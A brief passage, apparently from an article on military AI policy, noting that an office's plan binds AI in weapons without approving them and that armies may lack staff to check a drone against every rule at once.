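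That office doesn't approve weapons, but the directive requires any AI in a weapon to be consistent with the office's plan. An army could therefore have reasonable rules for every function and still lack the staff to check whether a particular drone follows all of them at once.
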